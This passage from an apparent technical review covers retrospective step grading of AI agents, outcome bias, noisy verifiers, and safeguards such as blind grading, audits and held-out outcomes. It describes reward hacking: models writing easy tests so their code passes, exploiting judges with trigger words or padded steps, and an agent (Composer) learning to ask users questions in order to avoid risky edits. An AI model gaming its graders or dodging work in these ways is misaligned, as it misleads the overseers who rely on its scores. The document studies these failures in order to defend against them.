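The effect was smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In the half of the tasks with this statement, the lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by 4.2 points, compared with 18.1 points in the other half. (Both figures subtract the changes that occurred with an irrelevant note and after a success.) Without the statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, so switching isn't clearly wrong, and only the 4.2-point increase is plainly an error.

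A lucky success had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models with the lesson chose it again 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for models with an irrelevant note. One possible reason is that the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. Another is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs is to consider why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes a mistake.

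#### Differences between models and two remedies

The 11 models behind this average differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had been used, with either the lesson or the irrelevant note. Opus correctly wrote in one of its lessons that a single failure "is expected variance". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The table shows the share of next runs in which each of the other six chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

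| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson with decision-quality note | Lesson from single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
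| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The two remedies are a decision-quality note and a single instruction. The note adds three sentences to the writing instruction, telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, not to treat one outcome as proof, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. The single instruction replaces the two instructions with one for all runs, and invites the model to say so if nothing needs to change. It worked better on average, but it makes two changes at once, and neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

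Nakayashiki registered the design before collecting the data and scored the answers by a fixed rule, without a judge. However, he used Claude Opus 5.5 for most of the work, including the design and the analysis, and no outside person reviewed the work. The test was also easy because it included only failures where no tool had really broken. A judge that learns to excuse every failure would miss real faults.

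The experiment tests written lessons, not training labels, so its figures don't carry over to retrospective grading. A model can check a bad lesson against the log and ignore the lesson, as the strongest models did, but it can't reject a bad label during training. However, training combines labels from many runs, so one unlucky run matters less than one prominent lesson. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on a judge that grades steps.

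### The case for showing the judge what followed

A judge that stops reading at the step it is grading loses much useful information. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured how much, using GPT-5.5 and 181 medical cases. In the foresight condition, the model requested evidence one item at a time and then made a diagnosis. In the hindsight condition, it first saw the complete case, without the correct diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh session then made a diagnosis from those facts alone. Accuracy was 33.1 percent with three requests in foresight and 73.5 percent with three facts in hindsight.

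Some requests returned nothing new, so the foresight sessions had only 2.09 facts on average. When Ling gave the hindsight sessions the same number of facts, they still reached 63.0 percent. Part of the remaining gap may come from the test's design, because a model that has read the whole case has probably formed a diagnosis and can choose facts that lead the next session to it. Still, the result supports retrospective grading, since a judge that reads the whole run should be much better at recognizing which search or test mattered.

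It also shows what is unfair about such grading. The model that recognized the useful facts afterwards couldn't find them beforehand, even with a list of possible requests. A judge that marks an agent down for missing the decisive test is holding the agent to a standard the judge itself might not have met.

#### RLHS

*RLHS* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, makes a different argument for showing consequences. It addresses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. People usually rate an answer right after reading it, so they have to predict how useful it will be, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. Suppose the purchasing agent falsely tells the user that a supplier delivers the next day. The pleased user gives a good rating, then finds out the truth three days later. Training on that first rating teaches the agent to make attractive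 promises.

Liang and colleagues instead simulate what happens after the answer and show this to the evaluator before asking for a rating. In the example, the evaluator would learn that the part didn't arrive the next day. They tested the method on three tasks in which a model advises people, and in experiments with human participants. The method gave users significantly better results than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that it helps even if the simulated consequences are the model's own predictions. They concede that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages, as in a long agent run.

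#### MONA

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and stops rewarding steps for their later results. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step receives credit for everything that follows, so an agent can learn a plan whose early steps make a later reward easier to get, even when no person would approve of the plan. MONA changes the credit for a step:

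ordinary credit = reward at this step + rewards at all later steps

MONA credit = reward at this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer, a person or a model, bases its approval of each step on how useful it expects the step to be. Later results don't change the credit for earlier steps, so the agent is "myopic" even though the overseer looks ahead.

In one MONA experiment, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the reward depends on passing the tests, ordinary training encourages the agent to write easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step is rewarded only for the overseer's approval, so writing weak tests brings no benefit later. This prevented the exploit without anyone having to detect it. MONA might also have stopped Composer from asking users questions to avoid risky edits, since a question would earn credit only if the overseer thought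 it useful.

The drawback is that the agent can learn no more than the overseer can foresee. Ling's results suggest that this is a serious limit when the overseer is a language model, because it may be poor at forecasting which evidence will matter. MONA also depends on the kind of prediction that Liang and colleagues distrust, and an agent could learn to write steps that merely sound promising. *RLHS* instead relies on consequences that the agent may learn to manipulate.

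*RLHS* and *MONA* both have the evaluator judge by a predicted consequence, not by the single result the run happened to have. *RLHS* shows a plausible consequence from a simulation, which a developer could repeat to average out luck, and *MONA* asks the overseer for an expected consequence, so neither is an argument for telling a judge that this particular customer complained. The methods differ in who makes the forecast and in whether credit passes back to earlier steps.

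### A right answer and a lucky result

Much of the evidence for retrospective grading comes from judges that had a reference answer, which is different from the run's result. Terry Gilliam directed *Brazil* whatever the search agent did, so a judge that knows this knows the right answer. The purchasing agent's final price depends partly on its decisions and partly on whether the supplier raised its prices overnight, and the user's reaction adds more chance. HindSearch gained far more from hints with the reference answer than from hints without it. This supports giving judges the right answer, but it is little evidence on whether they should see how the run ended.

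A result can still be legitimate evidence when the judge knows little else. Suppose a judge thinks there is an even chance that the agent chose its supplier soundly. Sound choices end well 80 percent of the time and unsound ones 40 percent. After a bad ending, the chance that the choice was sound is:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

The judge should therefore lower its estimate from 50 to 25 percent. If it instead has a log of 240 earlier orders, one more bad result should barely change its estimate. Outcome bias means reacting more strongly than this calculation justifies. The more the judge already knows about how often a choice works, the less the ending should change its estimate, and the more likely a large change in its grade is a mistake.

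When an action is a gamble, its success rate serves as the reference answer. A developer who knows that asking for a discount works 20 percent of the time can give the judge that figure instead of the result of one request.

A reference answer removes luck but not hindsight bias. If the judge sees that an eighth supplier sells the part for 9.50 euros, it may mark the agent down for stopping its search, although nothing in the run suggested that a cheaper supplier existed. The lesson to keep searching is still good if further searches are usually worthwhile, but bad if this case was exceptional. The judge can't tell which is true from one run, even with the right answer.

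### Designs that limit the bias

#### Grade blind, then grade again

The judge first reads the run only up to the step it is grading, and records a grade, its reasons and its confidence. It then reads the rest, and may change the grade only if it can name a fact that the first reading got wrong, such as whether a search returned anything relevant. The run's failure is not enough to justify a change. The developer can train on the steps where the two grades agree and send the others to a person.

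If a run has n steps of equal length, a judge that rereads it from the start up to each step reads (n + 1) ÷ 2 times as much text as in a single reading. That is 5.5 times as much for 10 steps and 30.5 times for 60. Systems that reuse the computation for text they have already read can avoid most of the extra computation.

Researchers have tested related ideas but not this one. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, have a fresh copy of a model judge a question before seeing context that might bias it. They applied this to discrimination and models' tendency to agree with the user.

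In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had agents list their main claims, the checks that support them and their confidence in each before reading a user's complaint. Bui tested five Gemini models on reviews of code changes. On one benchmark, mistaken criticism made them abandon correct work in 8.9 to 28.4 percent of cases without the list and at most 0.23 percent with it. Writing the same list after reading the complaint recovered very little of the gain, so the benefit came from committing to an assessment early rather than from thinking more carefully.

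The list didn't always help. On 20 reviews of professional reports, the strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, made no such errors without the list and made them in 6.7 percent of cases with it. Telling models to be more stubborn also reduced mistaken reversals, but only by making them reject valid corrections too. A blind first grade could have the same side effect if the judge becomes reluctant to change it, so a test should count both the valid corrections the judge rejects and the biased grades that blind grading prevents.

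A developer can also divide the work between judges. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, a separate check uses the later evidence to determine whether a system invented facts or used information before it was available, but it doesn't score the decision. For an agent's run, one judge could grade the decisions without seeing how the run ended, while another uses the full record to check claims such as a promised delivery date.

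#### Compare repeated runs of one task

Luck matters less when the judge can compare several attempts. Suppose one way of choosing a supplier succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 50 percent. With one attempt each, the better method succeeds more often in 40 percent of comparisons, the worse one does in 10 percent, and the rest are ties. With eight attempts each, the better method succeeds more often in 85 percent of comparisons and the worse one in about 6 percent.

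Comparison also cancels any bias that raises or lowers all grades equally, but not a bias that favors some steps over others. Suppose a routine step succeeds 60 percent of the time and an unusual one 75 percent. If the judge excuses half of the routine step's failures and none of the unusual one's, it approves the routine step 80 percent of the time and the unusual one 75 percent, so the agent learns to prefer the step that fails more often.

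Group comparison is the best tested of these designs for training agents. GRPO, GiGPO and Yin and colleagues' citation check all use it, but with simulators or known answers. In deployment, a developer would have to group logged runs that had similar requests, and differences between users and suppliers would add noise.

#### Ask only what was knowable

The simplest design keeps the full record in the prompt and tells the judge to consider only what the agent could have known at the time. Jhang's short forecasts suggest that this can work, but the decision-quality note in *Lessons from Luck* had uneven results, eliminating the error for Gemini 3.8 Flash and hardly changing it for Qwen 3.8 Max. Using the same prompt for successful and failed runs is another easy precaution. Asking where the agent went wrong implies that it made an error, and a judge should be able to answer that every step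 was reasonable.

An instruction can't remove what the judge learned in training. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models economic data from a particular month and asked them to predict markets. When the data carried the wrong date, the predictions followed the date, so data labeled as coming from the 2008 financial crisis produced gloomier forecasts. All six 2026 models tested did this. Jia also cites research in which models told to ignore later knowledge still performed 52 percent differently from models that lacked it. Most deployment runs are newer than the judge's training data, so the problem matters mainly when a developer regrades old logs with a new model.

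A developer can measure how much the ending affects a judge before relying on any of these designs. The test takes a set of runs, gives each a good and a bad ending at random, and compares the grades for the steps before the ending:

outcome sensitivity = mean grade with a good ending − mean grade with a bad ending

The steps are identical, so a judge that follows the instruction should score close to zero. Some runs should also have an early fault that the ending reveals, because otherwise a judge that ignores every ending would look perfect. The test needs no reference answers, and a developer can run it on ordinary deployment logs by rewriting only the user's last message.

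## Whether the extra signal is worth the extra error

A judge's labels are worth adding if they reveal the better choices in fewer runs than the outcomes alone would. That depends on the judge's accuracy and on how much one step changes the chance of success. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

### Counting runs for one choice

Suppose that at one point the purchasing agent can either search for another supplier or stop, and that searching raises the run's chance of success from 45 to 55 percent. The developer has logs of both choices and wants to know which is better. A common standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none. This requires:

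runs per choice = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs in which each choice gets a good mark, and 7.85 follows from the 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level. If the developer marks each run by its outcome, the bracket is 0.495 and the squared difference is 0.01, so the developer needs 389 runs of each choice. The table compares this with the number of runs needed with three judges that mark only the step.

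| Source of the mark | Good marks for searching | Good marks for stopping | Runs per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 55% | 45% | 389 |
| Judge that is wrong 30% of the time in each direction (J = 0.4) | 70% | 30% | 21 |
| Judge that echoes the outcome (J = 0.07) | 58.5% | 51.5% | 789 |
| Judge that prefers the worse choice (J = −0.1) | 45% | 55% | No number is enough |

A mediocre judge that evaluates the step itself needs about a nineteenth as many runs as the echoing judge. The echoing judge approves 90 percent of steps in successful runs and 20 percent in failed ones, whatever the agent did. That 70-point gap makes it look excellent when checked against outcomes, but its approvals depend on the agent's choice only through the outcome, so its J for the choice is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. Any judge that relies only on the ending needs at least as many runs as the outcome it copies.

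When J is negative, more runs make the developer more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. After 389 runs of each choice, the developer has an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result in favor of stopping.

When about half of the runs succeed, the bracket in the formula is close to its maximum of 0.5 for the outcome, and it can't be larger for the judge. The judge therefore needs fewer runs than the outcome whenever its J is larger than the step's effect on the chance of success. In the example, the break-even J is about 0.1, which a judge that is wrong 45 percent of the time in each direction would reach. When success is rare, the break-even J is higher relative to the effect. If searching raises success from 5 to 10 percent, the effect is 0.05, but a judge that approves about half of all steps needs a J of nearly 0.1 to require as few runs as the outcome.

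Longer runs lower the break-even because each step has less influence on the outcome. Suppose k steps matter equally, and at each one the agent takes the better option half the time, independently of the others. Together the steps explain at most all of the variation in the outcome, so the squares of their effects add up to at most 1, and each step changes the chance of success by at most 1 ÷ √k.

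| Steps that matter | Largest effect of one step, and rough break-even J | Runs per choice with the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 94 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 389 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1,566 |

A judge with a J of 0.4 would need 21 runs in every row if its accuracy stayed the same. But judges get worse at finding the decisive step as runs get longer, so their advantage grows more slowly than the table suggests.

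### Errors that repeat

The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent from run to run. But a judge that is wrong 30 percent of the time could instead be always right about seven out of ten kinds of choice and always wrong about the other three. Its average J would still be 0.4, but it would mislead the agent about those three kinds no matter how many runs the developer collects.

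Comparing outcomes would soon be more accurate than using this judge. In the example, the better choice has the higher success rate in 70 percent of comparisons after about 14 runs per choice, and in 99.7 percent after 389. The judge would stay at 70 percent. Step labels are therefore most useful when runs are scarce and the judge's mistakes vary from run to run. A judge that repeats its mistakes is more harmful to a developer with plenty of runs. Both kinds of judge can have the same average J, so the developer needs to measure J separately for different kinds of step.

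### When most steps make no difference

Long runs may also consist mostly of steps that don't affect the result. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls a step "routine" if every action the agent might take there leads to the same distribution of results, and "critical" otherwise. The share of critical steps is the "decision density", ρ. The order in which the purchasing agent looks up its seven prices doesn't affect the result, so perhaps two of its ten steps are critical, giving a ρ of 0.2.

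On routine steps, GRPO's upward and downward pushes cancel only on average, so in any one batch they add noise. A perfect step judge would give routine steps no credit. Pernot and Retault show that, under certain assumptions, the ratio of signal to noise in the training update is then better than GRPO's by a factor that grows as 1 ÷ √ρ. With an imperfect judge, the factor is instead proportional to:

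1 ÷ √(ρ + σ²)

Here σ² measures the random error that the judge's credits add to the update per step. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, a perfect judge (σ² = 0) gives a factor of 2.2 at a density of 0.2 and 7.1 at a density of 0.02. When σ² is 0.05, the factors fall to 2.0 and 3.8, and adding routine steps can never raise the factor above 4.5.

The judge therefore keeps its full advantage only while its error stays below the decision density. This is consistent with the falling break-even, because as the share of routine steps grows, a noisy judge becomes more useful compared with the outcome but falls further short of a perfect judge. That shortfall is a reason to leave a step unlabeled, rather than label it noisily, when it probably doesn't matter. Pernot and Retault similarly suggest excluding routine steps from training once a developer can detect them.

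Pernot and Retault tested the theory in an artificial game with four choices that matter and up to 50 routine moves after each. Perfect credit gave a signal-to-noise ratio 17.4 times that of a GRPO-like method when only one step in 51 was critical, and 2.3 times when every step was. Training speed improved much less. The method that credits individual steps reached the target score in 102 updates instead of 225 when one step in 51 was critical, and took about as long as the GRPO-like method when every step was. It estimated the value of each situation by playing on from it eight times, which a deployed agent can't do, and the player was a tiny network, not a language model. The theory covers only random error, and they warn that a judge with a systematic bias can push training in the wrong direction.

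### What happens when rewards are wrong at random

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show how an imperfect judge changes the reward that the model receives:

average observed reward, given the true reward = false positive rate + J × true reward

When the true reward is 0, the judge's average reward equals its false positive rate. When the true reward is 1, the average is 1 minus the false negative rate, which equals the false positive rate plus J. The earlier judge, with a J of 0.6, approves 30 percent of bad steps and 90 percent of good ones, so its averages are 0.3 and 0.9. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant 0.3 and leaves a difference of 0.6 between good and bad steps, compared with 1 under the true reward.

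The formula requires that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the step is good or bad, not on its wording or type. When that holds and the developer knows both error rates, the developer can correct each reward by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J. The corrected rewards are right on average. In the example, a 1 becomes 1.17 and a 0 becomes −0.5, so good steps average 1 and bad steps average 0.

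This correction adds no information, so it doesn't reduce the number of runs in the first table. GRPO's standardization would cancel it, so Cai and colleagues feed the corrected values into training after that stage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from this kind of correction with real checkers.

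#### The sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze how such errors affect GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. On average, the advantage of a good attempt exceeds that of a bad one by J divided by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Training therefore makes good attempts more common if J is positive, makes bad ones more common if J is negative, and has no direction if J is zero. They predict that random errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends, so a J of 0.5 about doubles the number of training steps. Their analysis concerns the average update. Random variation matters too, so halving J roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect a difference.

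To test the prediction, they trained a 3B model on 10,239 programming problems and flipped the results of the correctness checks at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the test problems on the first try.

| J | Wrong programs approved | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
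| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

In the first row, the judge was only slightly misleading, with a J of −0.1, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability. The rows with a positive J support the prediction about speed, but training lasted only two passes through the data, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

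The judges in the two rows with a J of 0.3 make different kinds of error. At the start of training, about one attempt in eight was correct. At that rate, only about 17 percent of approvals go to correct programs if the judge approves 70 percent of wrong ones, whereas a judge that never approves wrong programs rewards only correct ones. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are more dangerous.

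The same formula implies the reverse when most attempts are good. If 90 percent of attempts are right, an agent should learn more than twice as fast from a judge that approves too much as from one that rejects too much. Step labels often fit this case because most steps in successful runs are correct. False negatives may therefore be the more harmful error for them, but nobody appears to have tested this.

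#### Why experiments disagree about tolerance

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8B model on 374 short programming problems. They reversed the test results of every attempt in a random share of groups. The model's score stayed within 1 point of clean training when they reversed up to 20 percent of groups and within about 2 points at 30 percent, but dropped substantially at 40 percent. The test set had only 90 problems, so the true effect at 20 percent could be from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

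Reversing a whole group is a mild form of error because the other groups still rank their attempts correctly. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed 10 percent of individual attempts, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. A step judge usually misjudges individual steps, so its errors are probably closer to the more harmful individual reversals.

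Some models also tolerate much more error than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40 percent of mathematics questions. One 7B model reached 72.0 percent, against 75.9 percent with correct rewards. An 8B model from another developer collapsed with only 30 percent of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning there.

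Wrong reference answers can do more harm than random flips because they stay the same each time the model sees the question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level of such errors, with measurable losses at error rates of 20 to 30 percent. The models also reasoned less, and their average answer on competition problems shrank from 1,343 tokens with clean data to 932 when every reference answer was wrong.

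Gupta and Joshi attribute the apparent conflict with more optimistic studies to the kind of error. Zhu and Kang used a model's own mistakes as wrong answers, so training rewarded errors that a model tends to make anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong one, yet in most settings results with up to 30 percent wrong answers stayed close to those from clean training. One family of models tolerated up to 70 percent in mathematics and science but got worse at 50 percent on problems about graphs. Models that fitted the training data fastest were usually the least tolerant of wrong answers, which the study attributes to memorization.

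The main concern with retrospective grading is that a judge built on the same kind of model as the agent may approve the mistakes the agent tends to make. For example, it may approve of stopping after seven suppliers because it would have stopped there too.

Real judges produce mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate left a model worse than before, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. A judge with 81 percent accuracy would have a J of 0.62 if its errors were balanced and random, which should be more than enough for learning. The decline therefore suggests that the errors followed a pattern. Accuracy is also a cruder guide than J. In the programming experiment by Plesner and colleagues, a 30B judge led to a best score of 0.871 and a 4B judge of the same design to 0.704. Each result comes from a single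 training run.

### Errors that training makes more common

Random errors stay equally common throughout training, but an exploitable error becomes more common because the model learns to produce whatever causes it. Suppose a judge wrongly approves any bad step that has a certain feature and makes no other mistakes. If 5 percent of bad steps initially have the feature, the judge has a J of 0.95 and would pass almost any test. Once training has led every bad step to have the feature, the judge approves them all and its J is 0.

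In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added grading errors to a checker, one kind at a time. They trained two small models on long sums with decimals, for which a program can always compute the right answer. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, since the models learned to avoid that format.

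Wrongly approving answers was more harmful. A checker that accepted any answer close enough to the right one was approving nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all attempts then earned the same reward, and the model stopped improving.

The researchers also had the checker approve any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy was 85.6 percent after clean training, but it leveled off at 64.3 percent with one word and fell to 0.6 percent with another. The results differed because each word went with a different style of answering. With the first word, the model mostly kept calculating correctly and just added the word, while with the second it switched to a style in which it made up the result.

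The harm depended on how much reward the feature brought and how often the model used it at the start. A feature that earned the false reward only half the time didn't spread. The overall error rate predicted the harm poorly. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but only stopped the model from improving.

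The same thing happens with judges nobody has tampered with. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs against one judge, five of which collapsed, mostly into answers with no content. This behavior was established within about 170 steps. They also point to a judge that caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. Testing a judge only before training can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy on the model's later answers.

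#### Step scores as a target

Models can also learn to exploit a process reward model, the kind of learned step judge that DeepSeek abandoned. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 43 percent of a model's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers, so much of the gain came from wording. In another study, a small model trained directly on a step judge's scores fell from 71.1 to 31.2 percent on school mathematics. This drop did not occur when the judge was used only for groups in which every attempt had failed. GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from those groups.

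Some of the damage comes from how developers combine step scores. Suppose a judge scores nine steps of the purchasing run at 0.9 each and the recommendation at 0.1, for a total of 8.2 and an average of 0.82. If the agent repeats five look-ups, also scored at 0.9 each, the total rises to 12.7 and the average to 0.85, although the recommendation is as bad as before.

To fix this in mathematical reasoning, researchers have proposed scoring a run by its worst step. This min form replaces the sum of the step scores with the minimum. The purchasing run then gets 0.1 with or without the extra look-ups, and the agent can raise its score only by improving the recommendation.

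The min form suits chains of reasoning, where one wrong step usually spoils the answer. It fits agents less well because they can recover from errors. It is also sensitive to false negatives. A judge that wrongly gives a low score to 10 percent of good steps will do so at least once in 65 percent of flawless ten-step runs and 99.8 percent of flawless 60-step runs. Because shorter runs have fewer chances of a low score, the min form also favors an agent that asks the user a question and stops, much as Composer learned to do. It doesn't protect against a feature that makes every step look good.

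### How much of this applies to agents

Nearly all of these experiments concern single answers in mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most use mathematical tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers that grade agents, but no study of how those checkers' errors affect training.

No published study appears to have varied the error rate of step labels on agents' runs while holding everything else fixed. The nearest evidence comes from *Drowning in Routine* and from *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which trained controllers for simulated machines using only comparisons. When 25 percent of the comparisons were reversed independently, a method that learned the value of each situation held up significantly better than one that didn't. When the errors were correlated, as a model judge's are likely to be, the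 two methods didn't differ significantly in any of six tests.

Two results from language agents agree with the experiments on single answers. Relabeling without AgentHER's confidence threshold produced more invalid pairs and a smaller gain, and with SEAgent's untuned judge, the agent performed worse after training than before. But both comparisons changed more than the error rate, so neither shows what error rate is too high for step labels.

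Applying the thresholds from single answers to step labels would be risky for two reasons. A judge that misreads the purchasing agent's first search may mislabel every later step, so one mistake can affect ten labels. But when a developer adds step labels to the outcome reward, the outcome can still correct some of the judge's mistakes. These effects work in opposite directions, and it is unknown which is larger.

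### Ways to limit the damage

#### Credits that add up to the outcome

A developer can let the outcome set the total credit for a run and use the judge only to divide it among the steps. In the failed purchasing run, GRPO gives each of the ten steps −0.58, or −5.8 in total. If the judge assigns 40% of the blame to the recommendation, that step gets −2.32 and the other nine get about −0.39 each, which still adds up to −5.8.

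An extra look-up then earns nothing by itself, because it only takes a share of a fixed total. The rule also weakens exploitable errors. If a feature attracts the judge's attention without affecting success, it gets extra credit in successful runs and extra blame in failed ones, and the two nearly cancel within a group. For this to work, the judge must divide the credit without knowing how the run ended, because otherwise it could credit the feature in successes and ignore it in failures.

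The rule doesn't correct a judge that blames the wrong step. If the shares can only be positive, it also can't reward the correct look-ups in a failed run. When every attempt in a group fails, the total is zero, so the judge can add information only by balancing credit for some steps against blame for others.

#### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best behavior unchanged whatever the environment. If Φ is the score of a situation, called its potential, the reward added to each step is:

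extra reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1, and a judge estimates the purchasing agent's chance of success as 0.3 at the start, 0.4 after the search and 0.6 after the comparison. The potential must be 0 at the end of a run, so the extra rewards are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.6, which add up to −0.3. If the judge had overestimated the chance after the comparison as 0.9, the extra rewards would be +0.1, +0.5 and −0.9, which also add up to −0.3. The sum depends only on the starting estimate, so every run of this request gets the same total adjustment, and a success still earns exactly 1 more than a failure.

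Ordinary GRPO gives every step the run's total reward, so the adjustment cancels out within the group and the judge has no effect. To benefit from the judge, the developer has to credit each step with its own change in potential, as Pernot and Retault do. The credits still add up to the outcome minus the starting estimate, but if the judge's estimate after the comparison is too high, the comparison gets too much credit and the recommendation too much blame. The theorem therefore gives less protection against the judge's mistakes when the judge has more influence over individual steps.

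The potential must also depend only on the situation at the time, so a judge used for shaping has to grade without seeing what came next. A retrospective judge that has read the ending might give the start of a failed run 0.1 and the start of a successful one 0.8. Shaping would then adjust the two runs' totals by different amounts, leaving the success at 0.2 and the failure at −0.1, a gap of 0.3 instead of 1.

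#### An audited sample

The developer can estimate J by checking a random sample of labels. Cai and colleagues do a version of this during training, sending a small random share of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected to a second checker and scaling up the number it overturns to estimate the total. They treat the accepted answers as correct, because such rules rarely approve wrong ones. A model judge often approves wrong steps, so its developer has to check accepted steps too.

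Suppose a judge approves 8,000 steps and rejects 2,000. People check 400 of the approved steps and find 40 bad ones, then check 200 of the rejected steps and find 60 good ones. At those rates, the judge wrongly approved about 800 steps and wrongly rejected about 600.

| | Good steps | Bad steps |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7,200 | 800 |
| Rejected | 600 | 1,400 |

The judge is 86 percent accurate, and 90 percent of its approvals are right, but it approves 800 of the 2,200 bad steps, a false positive rate of 36 percent. It also rejects 600 of the 7,800 good steps, a false negative rate of 8 percent, so J is about 0.56. With 600 checked steps, the true J could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.65. That sample is large enough to show that J is above the break-even in the first example, but not to measure J for each kind of step.

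Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. An agent's developer could also sample more of the kinds of step that have become more common since the last update, because an exploited error would appear there first. Human auditors also make mistakes and often disagree about which step was decisive, so audits work better for narrower questions, such as whether a search was redundant.

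#### Outcomes the judge never sees

As a last safeguard, the developer can set aside some real runs and keep their outcomes out of the judge's prompts, the judge's tuning and the agent's training. After each update, the developer compares the judge's average mark on these runs with how often they succeeded. If the marks rise while success stays the same or falls, the agent has probably learned to raise its marks without getting better at the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run on logic puzzles in which the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250.

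The comparison is useful only if the judge can't see the outcomes. The echoing judge in the first example agrees closely with the outcomes it was given, so it would look reliable even if it assessed the steps poorly.

A developer might also train partly on trusted outcomes. Egashira and colleagues tried this by alternating between the faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker. Occasional real outcomes are therefore better for detecting that a judge is being exploited than for repairing the damage.

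Detecting a fall in the success rate also takes many runs. By the formula for the first table, detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 290 reserved runs for each version of the agent, and detecting a fall to 75 percent takes about 1,090. A firm that reserves a tenth of its thousand monthly runs could reliably detect only falls of about 18 points or more from one month to the next.
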